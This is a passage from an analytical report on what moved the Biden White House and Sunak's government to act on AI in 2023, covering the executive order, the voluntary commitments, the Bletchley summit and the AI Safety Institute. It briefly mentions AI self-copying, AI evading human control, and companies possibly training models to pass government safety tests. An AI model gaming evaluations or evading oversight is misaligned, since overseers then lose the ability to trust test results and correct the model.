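Since then the US has preferred to deal with China directly. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue on AI, with a channel for incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reported that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI under human control. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that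 the US Treasury Secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement included this.

### An option or a comparison

In 2023, a mainstream politician could propose an international AI agency without serious harm to their career. In that sense the idea had become acceptable policy, although the evidence is weaker than it first looks. Guterres's support is not strong evidence, because a UN Secretary-General can be expected to favour UN agencies. Sunak's support is better evidence, but within five months he had turned to a panel modelled on the IPCC instead. Senators neither ridiculed Altman's suggestion of an agency nor took it up.

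An international agency did not become a policy option in the way licensing did. Blumenthal and Hawley wrote down what their oversight body would do, but the detailed designs for an international agency came from companies, academics and campaigners, and no government at Bletchley put forward its own. Most officials used the comparison "an IAEA for AI" as shorthand for a serious risk that crossed borders. The expert warnings probably encouraged that use, because a statement that ranks AI with nuclear war brings the nuclear agency to mind.

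An agency could still be created, since institutions like this take years to set up. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it began work in July 1957. About as much time has now passed since Altman's testimony, and the two countries whose consent matters most have agreed to a dialogue.

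## What insiders and reporters say moved the White House

President Biden could order federal agencies to act on AI without a vote in Congress, so the motives of a few people mattered more in the White House than in the Senate. Several of those people have described what moved them to act, and most of their accounts begin with ChatGPT.

### The chatbot in the Oval Office

In June 2023, four months before Biden signed Executive Order 14110, CNN published a detailed account by Diamond, *From ChatGPT to executive orders*. It describes an early April meeting at which an aide asked ChatGPT to summarise *New Jersey v. Delaware*, a Supreme Court case about rights to the Delaware River, and turn it into a Bruce Springsteen song. Biden had joked with Springsteen a few weeks earlier that the case gave Delaware a claim to him. The song wowed the president. The meeting also covered cybersecurity and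 jobs, and by the end Biden had reminded his aides that AI should be a top priority.

Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, gave the demonstration. In TIME's *Arati Prabhakar*, she recalled that they also had the chatbot explain the case to a first grader and write a legal brief. Biden then wanted to know how people would use the technology, what other countries were doing and what the risks were. In Landers and Barr (2023), *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, a White House official said Biden also saw AI-generated pictures of himself and his dog, and deepfake videos of himself.

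The accounts disagree about when Biden saw the chatbot demonstrated. Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, puts it in March, possibly before the press first reported the pause letter on 29 March. CNN's date is more likely to be right, because Diamond's report came about two months after the event and Levy's more than a year after. If so, the letter had been in the news for about a week when Biden saw the chatbot. But Diamond also wrote that people in the West Wing had known "for weeks" that AI should be a priority, which dates the change to around the release of GPT-4 in mid-March.

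Two people outside Biden's staff told CNN that ChatGPT had spurred the government to act. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had left the White House science office the previous summer, said ChatGPT had managed to "democratize the fear" that specialists already felt, and that Congress and the White House then stepped up their work. A member of the National AI Advisory Committee described a "wake-up call" inside the government. Both had less reason than a serving official to make the White House look alert. Some of the White House's outside advisers had worried that it was neglecting AI.

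CNN's article mentions the extinction statement, but in Diamond's words rather than an official's. Diamond also seems to place the statement among the events leading up to the demonstration, although it came out nearly two months afterwards. Reporters were including the warnings in their accounts of ChatGPT within weeks, which makes later memories of the order of events less reliable.

### The president's visitors

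On 4 May Vice President Harris and nine other senior officials met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. The White House (2023) summary of the meeting listed risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. The officials and executives discussed how open companies should be about their systems, how to test the systems, and how to protect them from attackers. Biden dropped in and told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger".

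Hinton had announced his departure from Google three days earlier, but the summary mentions neither him nor extinction. Press offices write such summaries for the public, so someone at the meeting may still have raised the subject.

There is better evidence that scientists' fears reached Biden in person. On 1 June, two days after the extinction statement, he told Air Force Academy graduates that he had met eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office, and that some of them were very worried that AI could overtake human thinking and planning. He attributed the worry to those scientists, not to the statement, and didn't say he shared it.

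Later that month Biden went to San Francisco to hear from people outside the industry. According to Fortune (2023), they included Jim Steyer, who runs the children's media group Common Sense Media; Joy Buolamwini, who studies bias in facial recognition; and Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology. The Spokesman-Review quoted Biden telling reporters that social media had "already shown us the harm that powerful technology can do".

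Tristan Harris had signed the pause letter and had said in a March talk that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because they failed to control AI. Politico reported that he and his colleagues also met that spring with Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who oversaw AI policy. Harris was therefore about as likely as anyone to talk to the president about extinction.

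In an NPR interview, KALW's *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence* (2023), he said he had focused instead on "truth, trust and democracy", giving the example of a fake video in which Biden announced a military draft. The group did not concentrate on specific proposals. Other conversations with officials covered remedies in detail, and the one he described was making companies liable for harm from the models they release. When the interviewer asked if he shared the researchers' fear, he said he didn't want to alarm people, though he thought the stakes were incredibly high. He may have judged that a president would respond more readily to a fake video of himself.

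Other visitors wanted the White House to address harms that were already happening. In July the vice president met leaders of consumer, labour and civil rights groups. According to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023), they wanted AI policy to centre on the rights of workers, consumers and communities. The order Biden signed in October covered those subjects at length.

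### From promises to an order

On 21 July seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share what they learned about risks. They also agreed to protect the weights of unreleased models from theft, make it easy for outsiders to report flaws, and develop watermarks or similar ways to identify AI-generated sound and images. They said they would publish their models' limitations, study social risks such as bias, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

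Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4. The pause letter had also used GPT-4 as its threshold. But the companies had a simpler reason to choose this threshold, since it exempted the products they were already selling.

The promises included no penalties for breaking them. A senior official told CNN beforehand that the government would use "appropriate methods" to hold companies to them, but did not say what those methods were. Eight more companies joined in September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reported that Apple had joined too.

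*Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report, described the executive order as building on these commitments, and the two texts support that description. Companies had promised to test their most capable models and protect model weights. The order required developers above the compute threshold to report their test results and explain how they protected the weights. The commitments also named self-copying as something to test for, three months before the order did. In these cases the government added a reporting duty to practices the companies had already accepted.

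The order was more than a follow-up to the commitments, though. In June, CNN and Fortune reported that chief of staff Jeff Zients's office was preparing government action while it sought the commitments, and CNN specifically mentioned executive orders. Top officials were meeting two or three times a week. These reports are better evidence than later recollections because they were written before anyone knew how the work would turn out. Officials had expected the order in the summer, but it came later.

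Who wrote the commitments is less clear. CNN's official said the companies were crafting them "in coordination with the White House", so the wording could have come from either side. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, said in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) that the code of conduct the G7 governments agreed in October was "built heavily" on the commitments the American companies had made in July.

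### Voice clones, a film and a former president

When the order came out, Reed told the Associated Press that Biden had been "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". The president had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software turn three seconds of a voice into a whole fake conversation. Boak and O'Brien wrote that this led him to prioritize labelling and watermarking, and that he also worried about scammers imitating a relative's voice to cheat older people.

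The pause letter also included watermarking among its longer-term demands, but Reed's explanation is more direct than inferring the letter's influence from the overlap between the two texts. The companies had already promised in July to work on watermarking.

Reed also said that he and Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about". Other news outlets repeated the story widely, sometimes as if the film had prompted the order.

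The film can't have prompted the White House to start planning executive orders, because CNN reported on that planning in June and the film didn't open until July. Reed didn't claim that it changed any decision. At most, it gave Biden a vivid picture of the loss of control that some researchers feared.

Barack Obama's role was also smaller than the headlines suggested. Landers and Barr wrote that he "helped draft" the policy, but the work they describe is meeting with industry leaders, academics, advocates and congressional leaders, and advising the White House. According to the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months*, which relied on NBC's reporting, he also joined conversations with Zients, Reed and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, at Biden's request. Biden first involved him in June, when the regular staff meetings had been going on for some time.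 An Obama aide said he pressed company heads on bias and discrimination as well as national security.

### What officials said later

Buchanan, who has spoken at the greatest length, was a Georgetown University professor when he joined the White House in 2021, and he became special adviser in 2023. At the CSIS event in December 2024, his interviewer, Gregory Allen, mentioned a complaint that Biden's AI documents seemed to come from different administrations. Buchanan replied that the same people had written them, and that the order made much of the vision in the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* more concrete. On this account, the order grew from work that began before ChatGPT.

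A year later, in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Jordan Schneider asked Buchanan how different groups had woken up to AI. Buchanan named OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper, which Amodei co-wrote, then GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He also named a 2023 New York Times article by Kevin Roose, which he said had reached a new group of non-technical people.

Buchanan probably meant Roose's February account of a long conversation with Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which Marcus had described to the Senate. He could also have meant Roose's May article in the Times on the extinction statement, but he mentioned neither the statement nor the pause letter in his answer. Neither appears in TIME's profile of Prabhakar.

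These omissions are only weak evidence that the letters didn't matter. The interviewers didn't ask about them, and officials have little to gain from saying that a petition moved them. Buchanan told ChinaTalk he was proud that the administration had restricted chip exports to China "before the whole world woke up". He has an interest in telling it that way, and he disclosed that he was by then also advising Anthropic. The political setting matters too, since Buchanan emphasised the order's "light touch" in December 2024, when Donald Trump had promised to revoke it.

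His remarks on danger also differ from the researchers'. According to its episode summary, Geopolitics Decanted's *All Things AI*, an interview about the order, explains why "Terminator AIs" aren't coming to kill us but evil people using AI might. A forum post, *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, quotes him telling the journalist Ezra Klein in 2025 that the administration had been "building a foundation for something that was coming" after it left office. He evidently expected much more powerful AI, but he seems to have worried more about people misusing it than about losing control of it.

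Several of these claims rest on more than one person's word, but the people were often colleagues.

| Claim | Who supports it | Are the accounts independent? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT made AI a priority | Serving officials; Venkatasubramanian; a member of the advisory committee | Largely, since two of the sources were outside Biden's staff |
| Officials were preparing action by June 2023 | Diamond; Fortune | Both relied on the White House, but the commitments soon followed |
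| Fake voices and pictures alarmed Biden | Reed; an unnamed White House official | No |
| Obama advised on the policy | An Obama aide; White House officials | Two offices, each with reason to like the story |
| The film added to Biden's worries | Reed | No, one witness |

### RAND and the Horizon fellows

In late 2023, Politico published several articles about a network of advisers funded by Open Philanthropy. The foundation gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and spends some of it on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. It had also funded the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement.

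Politico's article about RAND, a research organisation that works largely for the US government, bears most directly on the executive order. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had worked in Biden's White House until 2022. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny and summarised Politico's findings. According to the letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked mainly on section 4 of the order, which contains the reporting requirements for large models.

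RAND agreed that it had helped but described a smaller role. Its spokesperson said it had made initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, and that its researchers provided "technical expertise and analysis" when policymakers asked for it. RAND and its critics disagree about how much of the text came from RAND, but they agree that it helped, so its help is among the best-supported facts about how the order came about.

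Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. The match is some evidence that RAND influenced the order, but Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed it. If RAND was already helping with the draft, he may have been recommending measures he knew it contained. Cruz was also trying to show that the order was part of a censorship campaign, and RAND's role in drafting safety tests is poor evidence for that.

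Open Philanthropy's own records confirm that it first gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion. He put the money towards a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. A second record, Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation*, lists another $10.5 million in October 2023. The order was issued that same month, so the second gift is unlikely to have paid for much of the drafting.

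The other main target was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government. Open Philanthropy provided its first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Politico found that more than a dozen fellows worked in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, according to Lazzaro's (2023) summary for Fortune, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. It also found that three senators helping Majority Leader Schumer on AI each had a fellow, as did Senator Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

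The placements are documented, and a 1970 law allows non-profits to pay for them. Critics inferred from the placements that the fellows were steering Congress towards distant risks and away from rules that would restrict companies now. Blumenthal's case doesn't fit this very well, because his licensing framework would have covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and left out extinction. The fellows also worked mostly for Congress and the agencies, so they explain less of what the White House did.

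Buchanan has faced a similar charge. Records that the Washington Examiner obtained for *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) show that Matheny hired him from CSET, which Matheny had founded. CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. The same records weaken the charge that a donor paid for Buchanan's work, because they show that the federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month for the salary it continued to pay him.

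Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and had answered only to Biden and senior staff. The newspaper itself noted that ties to a think tank do not mean its donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often choose people who already agree with them. Buchanan had written about computing power in 2020, so he didn't need a donor to persuade him in 2023 that it mattered.

Advocates for other causes also had ties to the White House. Reed had worked for Common Sense Media before he joined Biden, and Tech Policy Press' *Bruce Reed* lists him as the group's current head of AI. The group's chief executive was one of the critics who met the president in San Francisco. These ties may help explain why Biden's aides so often compared AI with social media, although much of Washington made the same comparison.

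### Private advice and public warnings

Some of the people who advised the White House shared a funder and many concerns with the organisers of the extinction statement. Even so, private advice and public warnings should be counted separately, because they support different answers about what moved the White House.

RAND could have recommended reporting duties for large models even if nobody had signed an open letter. It had the staff, and Buchanan had been in the White House since 2021. If RAND's drafts explain section 4, that supports the explanation that advocates and proposals were already in place. The drafts could also plausibly explain how a phrase about AI evading human control got from the specialist literature into a presidential order, even though Biden's aides talked mostly about fakes and fraud.

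The public warnings could still have mattered if they led officials to ask for this advice or made it easier for Biden to accept. RAND said it was responding to requests, which officials may have made because ChatGPT had made AI urgent, because the letters had alarmed them, or because Matheny was a former colleague. The extinction statement came too late to have started the work, since Zients's office was already holding regular meetings earlier in the spring. The pause letter is harder to rule out because it appeared in the same few weeks. Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail, and the date of officials' first request to RAND would help settle the question.

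## What insiders and reporters say moved Downing Street

Britain's change of course is easier to date than the White House's because the government published its AI policy in a white paper on 29 March 2023, the day the press first reported the pause letter. By November it was hosting a summit on catastrophic risk, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had spoken publicly about human extinction.

### Policy on 29 March

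In the white paper, the UK government left AI to existing regulators, who would each apply a set of shared principles in their own field. Ministers wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology. They were especially wary of rules for foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, because they thought such rules would risk stifling innovation. Ritchie and colleagues, in their history of British AI policy, quote the white paper as saying that "it would be premature to take specific regulatory action" on these models.

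ChatGPT had been available for four months by then, and ministers acknowledged that such models might have to fit into their framework, but they decided to wait. This is some evidence that ChatGPT alone was not enough to move Downing Street, though white papers take months to write and GPT-4 had been out for only two weeks.

The white paper also contained early signs of the summit. It proposed a central unit to watch for risks that no single regulator covered, including "high impact but low probability" ones such as existential risks from AGI. Researchers at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) welcomed this and looked forward to advising on it. Ministers also saw an opportunity for the UK to "lead the global conversation" on regulating foundation models. The government therefore already knew about extreme risk and wanted to lead. The white paper had covered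 such risks in a box about risk assessment, but over the next ten weeks extreme risk became part of the prime minister's own agenda and the issue on which he wanted Britain to lead.

### The order of events

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 March | The government publishes the white paper; the press reports the pause letter |
| Mid-April | Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" appears in the Financial Times |
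| 17 April | Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, cites the pause letter in the House of Commons |
| Late April | The government announces a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce |
| 1 May | Hinton announces that he has left Google |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 26 May | The Guardian reports that Sunak is rethinking the white paper |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
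| Early June | Sunak visits Washington and announces a summit on AI safety |
| 12 June | Sunak tells a London technology conference that the companies will give early access to their models |
| June | Sunak appoints Hogarth to lead the taskforce |
| 26 October | Sunak warns of extreme risks in a speech at the Royal Society |
| 2 November | The taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute |

The extinction statement came too late to have started the change. On 24 May, six days before it appeared, Sunak and the three company heads issued a joint statement about their meeting, where they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). On 26 May, the Guardian described the white paper's suggestions as already out of date, according to CryptoSlate's *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak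 considering new rules to regulate AI*. A government spokesperson explained, "Some of this tech is moving so fast it's unknown."

The dates leave the pause letter, Hogarth's essay and Hinton's resignation as possible causes. The letter had certainly reached Parliament, where Collins referred to it less than three weeks after the first press reports. He argued that companies should have to show that their systems are safe, rather than users having to prove harm, which is close to the reasoning behind licensing. But he was speaking in a debate on a data protection bill, and his speech is evidence of one MP's views rather than Downing Street's.

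Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had invested in Anthropic and other AI companies, had also signed the letter. In his essay, he warned that the race to build superintelligent machines could destroy humanity, and wrote that people were "not powerless to slow down this race". He was working for the prime minister within about two months.

Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the AI Act, gave the pause letter most of the credit. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) quotes him as saying that everyone in the UK "was asleep at the wheel" until the letter came out in March, and that only then did Sunak begin to raise the alarm in earnest. His dating fits the record. But he had no inside knowledge of Downing Street, and he was defending his own law against a government that had implicitly criticised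 the EU's approach by taking a different one.

British commentators at the time put more weight on the later statement. Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, wrote on 7 June that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action. More accurately, the statement accelerated a change that had already begun. It may well have affected the summit, which Sunak announced about a week after the statement. It had less effect on his plans for regulation. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, described the government on 31 May as "keenly light touch".

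Sunak was also careful in public at first. On 12 June, according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*, he was asked whether he believed there was an existential risk. He replied with concerns about jobs and misuse by "bad actors", although Hassabis, who had signed the extinction statement, was speaking alongside him. Sunak may not yet have been convinced, or he may have been worried about press coverage.

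### The meeting of 24 May

TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives the fullest account of the meeting. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei sat across the cabinet table from Sunak and his officials, and they began by politely discussing opportunities for the British economy. Then Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. Two people with knowledge of the meeting said he asked why the three had signed a declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war.

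This account can't be quite right, because the extinction statement came out six days after the meeting. The three executives may have signed it before publication, and somebody may have shown Sunak the text. Or the sources, speaking more than a year later, may have merged two conversations. If Sunak did see an early copy, the extinction statement influenced the meeting while only a few people had access to it. The joint statement can't settle the question, since it mentions existential threats but not pandemics or nuclear war.

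The public record also doesn't establish who proposed the summit, which matters for judging the companies' influence. Ritchie and colleagues, citing a 2024 press report, write that the company heads discussed the severity of existential risk with Sunak and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. TIME reported that Sunak invited them to a summit his government was already planning. The joint statement refers only to "possible avenues for international collaboration". Both accounts could be true if officials had a vague plan and the executives encouraged it.

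Altman and Amodei had attended a White House meeting three weeks earlier, but the White House's summary of it did not mention existential threats. The executives might have become more outspoken since then, or the British side might have been keener to put the phrase on record. Either way, the first of Sunak's official statements on AI to use the phrase came out of a meeting with company heads who feared the technology, or said they did.

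Growth was also still on the agenda when Sunak met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, two days later. The UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) describes a conversation about opportunities for growth and Britain's ambition to be a "science and technology superpower".

### From national capability to safety testing

The taskforce is the best example of a specific decision that changed. The government created it in April with £100 million and modelled it on the group that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. Its main purpose was "sovereign capabilities", meaning that Britain should be able to build or run foundation models without depending entirely on foreign companies, and should use them widely in public services. Ministers also announced a secondary aim of making the country a standard bearer for safety.

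Hogarth, who had signed the pause letter and now decided how to spend the group's public budget, put safety first. He cited the extinction statement when he called on researchers to join him in June. In September the government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Bengio joined its advisory board. The government had promised the money before Hinton resigned and before the extinction statement, but its use changed afterward. That change is some of the clearest evidence that the warnings, or at least the people who gave them, affected what a government did.

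Sunak also referred to the warnings in his announcement on 12 June. "The very pioneers of AI are warning us," he said, and he described risks ranging from threats to freedom to "the most extreme risks of all". He then announced that the three companies would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety.

According to TIME, a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what that phrase meant. Officials asked the companies for their models' weights, which would have allowed deeper inspection than typing questions into a chat window. The companies refused to hand over the weights, their most valuable property, partly because other governments would then ask for the same. The officials dropped the request when they realised most of their planned tests would work through a chat window, and privately admitted that asking had been a mistake.

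Companies could still have watched the tests and trained a model to pass them. The two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs and that individual testers would not have to identify themselves. In return, testers would not type classified information into the models. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, explained that testers could still learn whether a model could help with weapons by asking it for detailed help with a harmless virus. A model that can give that help could do the same for a dangerous virus.

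On the second day of the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced that the taskforce would become a permanent body, with Hogarth as its chair. The institute's stated aim was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would once have expected such a body to go "extraordinarily wrong" but found it moved as fast as a start-up. But Irving said the science was not strong enough to rule out all risks, so the institute could find dangers in a model but couldn't certify it as safe.

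The institute depends on the companies' cooperation for access, which makes it a much milder remedy than a licence.

### Two scholarly accounts

Ritchie and colleagues wrote a narrative history based on official papers, speeches, parliamentary debates and press reports. They treat ChatGPT as the turning point because it galvanised concerns that the light-touch approach might be insufficient, and they describe the two open letters as adding to those concerns. They don't estimate how much each contributed. One of them, Markus Anderljung, also took part in the debate as a former adviser to the Cabinet Office and the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*. His involvement could affect which events seemed important to them, though it doesn't make their chronology less reliable.

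Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, uses a form of policy analysis that emphasises ideas. She finds that the UK shifted its approach in response to a perceived crisis and to a frame in which AI threatened humanity's public interest. Because the crisis was a matter of perception, somebody had to persuade ministers that they faced one, as problem brokers do in Kingdon's tradition.

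Cheung's finding supports the view that talk of a threat to humanity changed policy as well as speeches. It is less helpful for deciding where that talk came from, because she traces the widespread fear of existential threats to the release of generative models in late 2022 and early 2023, and so treats the products and the warnings as parts of one chain of causes. Her method also looks for the influence of ideas, which makes it likely to find some. But she argues that the power to set the agenda for digital policy is a distinct kind of power, and critics of Sunak's summit were asking who held it.

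### Britain's search for a role

Many observers thought Sunak mostly wanted a place for Britain in the world after it left the EU. He was unpopular at home, and an election was due by January 2025. Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that the summit was Sunak's attempt to show the UK was in the lead. Menon called it "insensitive" of the US to announce its own safety institute at the summit.

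Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the US, gave this reading some support when he said that Sunak had chosen existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums such as the G7. Ulnicane's *Governance fix* examines the G7's Hiroshima process and OECD reports alongside the British summit as the first international initiatives devoted to generative AI.

Even so, ambition explains why Sunak held a summit better than it explains why the summit focused on extreme risk. Ministers already wanted to lead the global conversation in March, when they gave extreme risk only a few words in their white paper. A prime minister looking for an issue that no other leader had taken up could have chosen extreme risk in 2022, but he would have had trouble getting other governments to come. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute who disliked the new focus, said in 2023 that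 arguments about superintelligence had been "very much on the fringes of credible discussion" and that this had changed dramatically in six months. The warnings probably made extreme risk respectable enough for Sunak to take up.

### Companies and advisers

Other critics saw an economic motive. OpenAI and Anthropic had both opened offices in London within the past year, and a summit about future dangers would not threaten their existing products. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, objected that AI was "already causing problems in the present". Reggie Babin, a former chief counsel to Senator Schumer, thought the British were reluctant to limit AI now because they hoped to gain more from it later.

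This explains the lack of regulation quite well, but it explains the change less well. The government had already chosen a light touch in March and didn't need talk of extinction to justify it. A government that only wanted to please the companies would also have been unlikely to ask for their model weights. But it quickly gave up that request, and TIME reported that officials thought it more important to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them.

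In September 2023 reporters also described links between Sunak's advisers and effective altruism, a movement that began at Oxford by asking how charitable donations could do the most good. Donors in the movement who worried about AI catastrophes funded three of the taskforce's four new partner organisations, including the Center for AI Safety. One of the taskforce's two researchers had received $1 million from Open Philanthropy. Matt Clifford, an adviser to the taskforce who led the summit negotiations, according to TIME, had urged attendees at an effective altruism conference in June to consider jobs in government. Luke Kemp, a researcher at CSER, worried that people with such close ties to the bodies they hoped to regulate could not be seen as objective regulators.

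The government disputed that the movement had influenced its policy and said that Clifford was not part of the movement's core. Open Philanthropy, accused of serving AI companies, replied that many groups it funded supported strong regulation despite the industry's objections. Haydn Belfield, a CSER researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, said that think tanks like his had been petitioning the government about extreme risks for years, and added, "I'm not sure we've gotten any better at it."

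Belfield's point is hard to dispute, because steady lobbying can't by itself explain a sudden change. Most of the appointments that reporters described also came after Sunak had met the company heads, and were partly a result of his new interest. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank in the same network, gave a similar account of what had changed. Its response to the white paper, *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), listed "heightened concern around societal-scale risks from AI" among the major developments since March.

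The network probably had more influence on what the government did next. In July the Centre for Long-Term Resilience presented *Frontier AI Regulation* to Sunak's special advisers on AI in Downing Street. By September both the taskforce and the summit were about "frontier AI". Jade Leung, who co-wrote the paper, became the institute's chief technology officer. As with RAND in Washington, people with a detailed proposal were available when a government started asking questions. British ministers adopted the paper's vocabulary and took up its ideas about testing, but left out its discussion of licences.

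### Warnings without a law

Sunak's language was strongest in October. In *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, Heale (2023) thought "Dr Doom" was a fair nickname for him after he raised the prospect of humanity "losing control of AI completely". The government had also published a dossier on AI up to 2030 and, according to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*, said it could not rule out an existential threat.

Sunak decided against rushing to regulate AI, which was not what most signatories of the pause letter had hoped for. Quartz's *UK PM Sunak warns against rush to regulate AI* quoted him asking how the government could write laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". In March ministers had called regulation premature because it might stifle innovation. By October Sunak was arguing that the government had to understand the risks first, which the new institute could work on. Tudorache said it made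 no sense to see a substantial risk and then "do nothing about it". Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, called Sunak an "inaction man".

The UK government moved a little further in February 2024. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its response to comments on the white paper, presented the institute as the first government-backed organisation of its kind. In a passage that Ritchie and colleagues quote, ministers expected that all countries would eventually want "targeted mandatory interventions" on the most capable systems, but they kept the existing approach for the time being.

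Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Kyle, the new technology secretary, soon called for "a bit of sense of humility" towards companies that invested more in innovation than the entire British state. No bill had appeared when Ritchie and colleagues finished their history in 2025. They suggest that ministers feared losing foreign investment, and note that Labour badly needed growth. *UK AI Governance at a Crossroads* (Unver and Odusola-Stevenson, 2025) still described the British approach as cross-sectoral and based on principles, much as the white paper had.

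The industry's message to ministers had also changed. The New Statesman (2026) reports that Hassabis, who had discussed existential threats with Sunak, later told Labour ministers that AI would bring growth and take over much of the civil service's administrative work.

The institute outlasted the politics that produced it, becoming the AI Security Institute in 2025 but keeping its basic objectives. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) reported that the institute was the only body outside the US to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. The institute's chief scientist had told TIME that keeping good relations with the companies was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". Coleman and Lawrence made a related complaint in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, arguing that Britain could not choose its own course on AI without leverage. They wrote in 2026,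 after the prime minister had disbanded the science and technology department and set up another AI taskforce, this time under Lord Vallance.

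## What attention counts, polls and experiments show

Accounts from inside government come from a handful of people who already knew the outcome when they gave them. Counts of speeches, searches and survey answers cover far more people and don't depend on memory. These counts are less helpful for identifying causes, because most of them track interest in AI generally, and nearly everything that could have raised that interest happened within the same few months.

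### Mentions of AI in parliaments

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, a statistical yearbook, counted mentions of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the parliamentary records of 80 countries. It found 1,247 in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023, a rise of 74%. The UK had the most in 2023, with 405, followed by the US with 240. In 2023, members of the US Congress proposed 181 bills related to AI, up from 88 the year before, and passed one. State legislators proposed 150, up from 61.

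The researchers credited ChatGPT with catching policymakers' attention, but they did not test that explanation against any other. Yearly totals can't separate ChatGPT's effect from the effects of GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement, all of which came in 2023. The totals also include any speech that contains the search phrase, so one about pupils cheating on homework counts the same as one about the end of humanity.

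The totals also depend on the counting method. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counted each parliamentary session once, however often members used the phrase in it, and covered a slightly different set of places. The total for 2023 fell to 1,557. Britain's running total since 2016 fell from 1,490 to 710, even though the new figure included an extra year, so much of its lead probably came from repeated mentions in the same sittings. Spain had the highest total under the new method.

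Both methods show attention rising, and mentions grew by another 21% in 2024, when the open letters were no longer news. Reports by US congressional committees mentioned AI 48 times in 2023 and 136 times over the full two-year session, so most of those mentions came in the second year if the two editions counted them the same way. Committee reports take months to write, so some delay is likely whatever caused the interest. Still, the growth looks more like a response to a technology people kept using than to a few weeks of alarming headlines.

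Speeches and proposals increased in 2023, but by the 2025 edition's count, countries passed 30 AI-related laws that year, fewer than in the record year of 2022. Governments published eight national AI strategies in 2023, down from 24 in 2019. These figures also don't show which policies legislators favoured. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), legislative activity was still growing at every level after US federal policy turned towards deregulation.

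### Events two weeks apart

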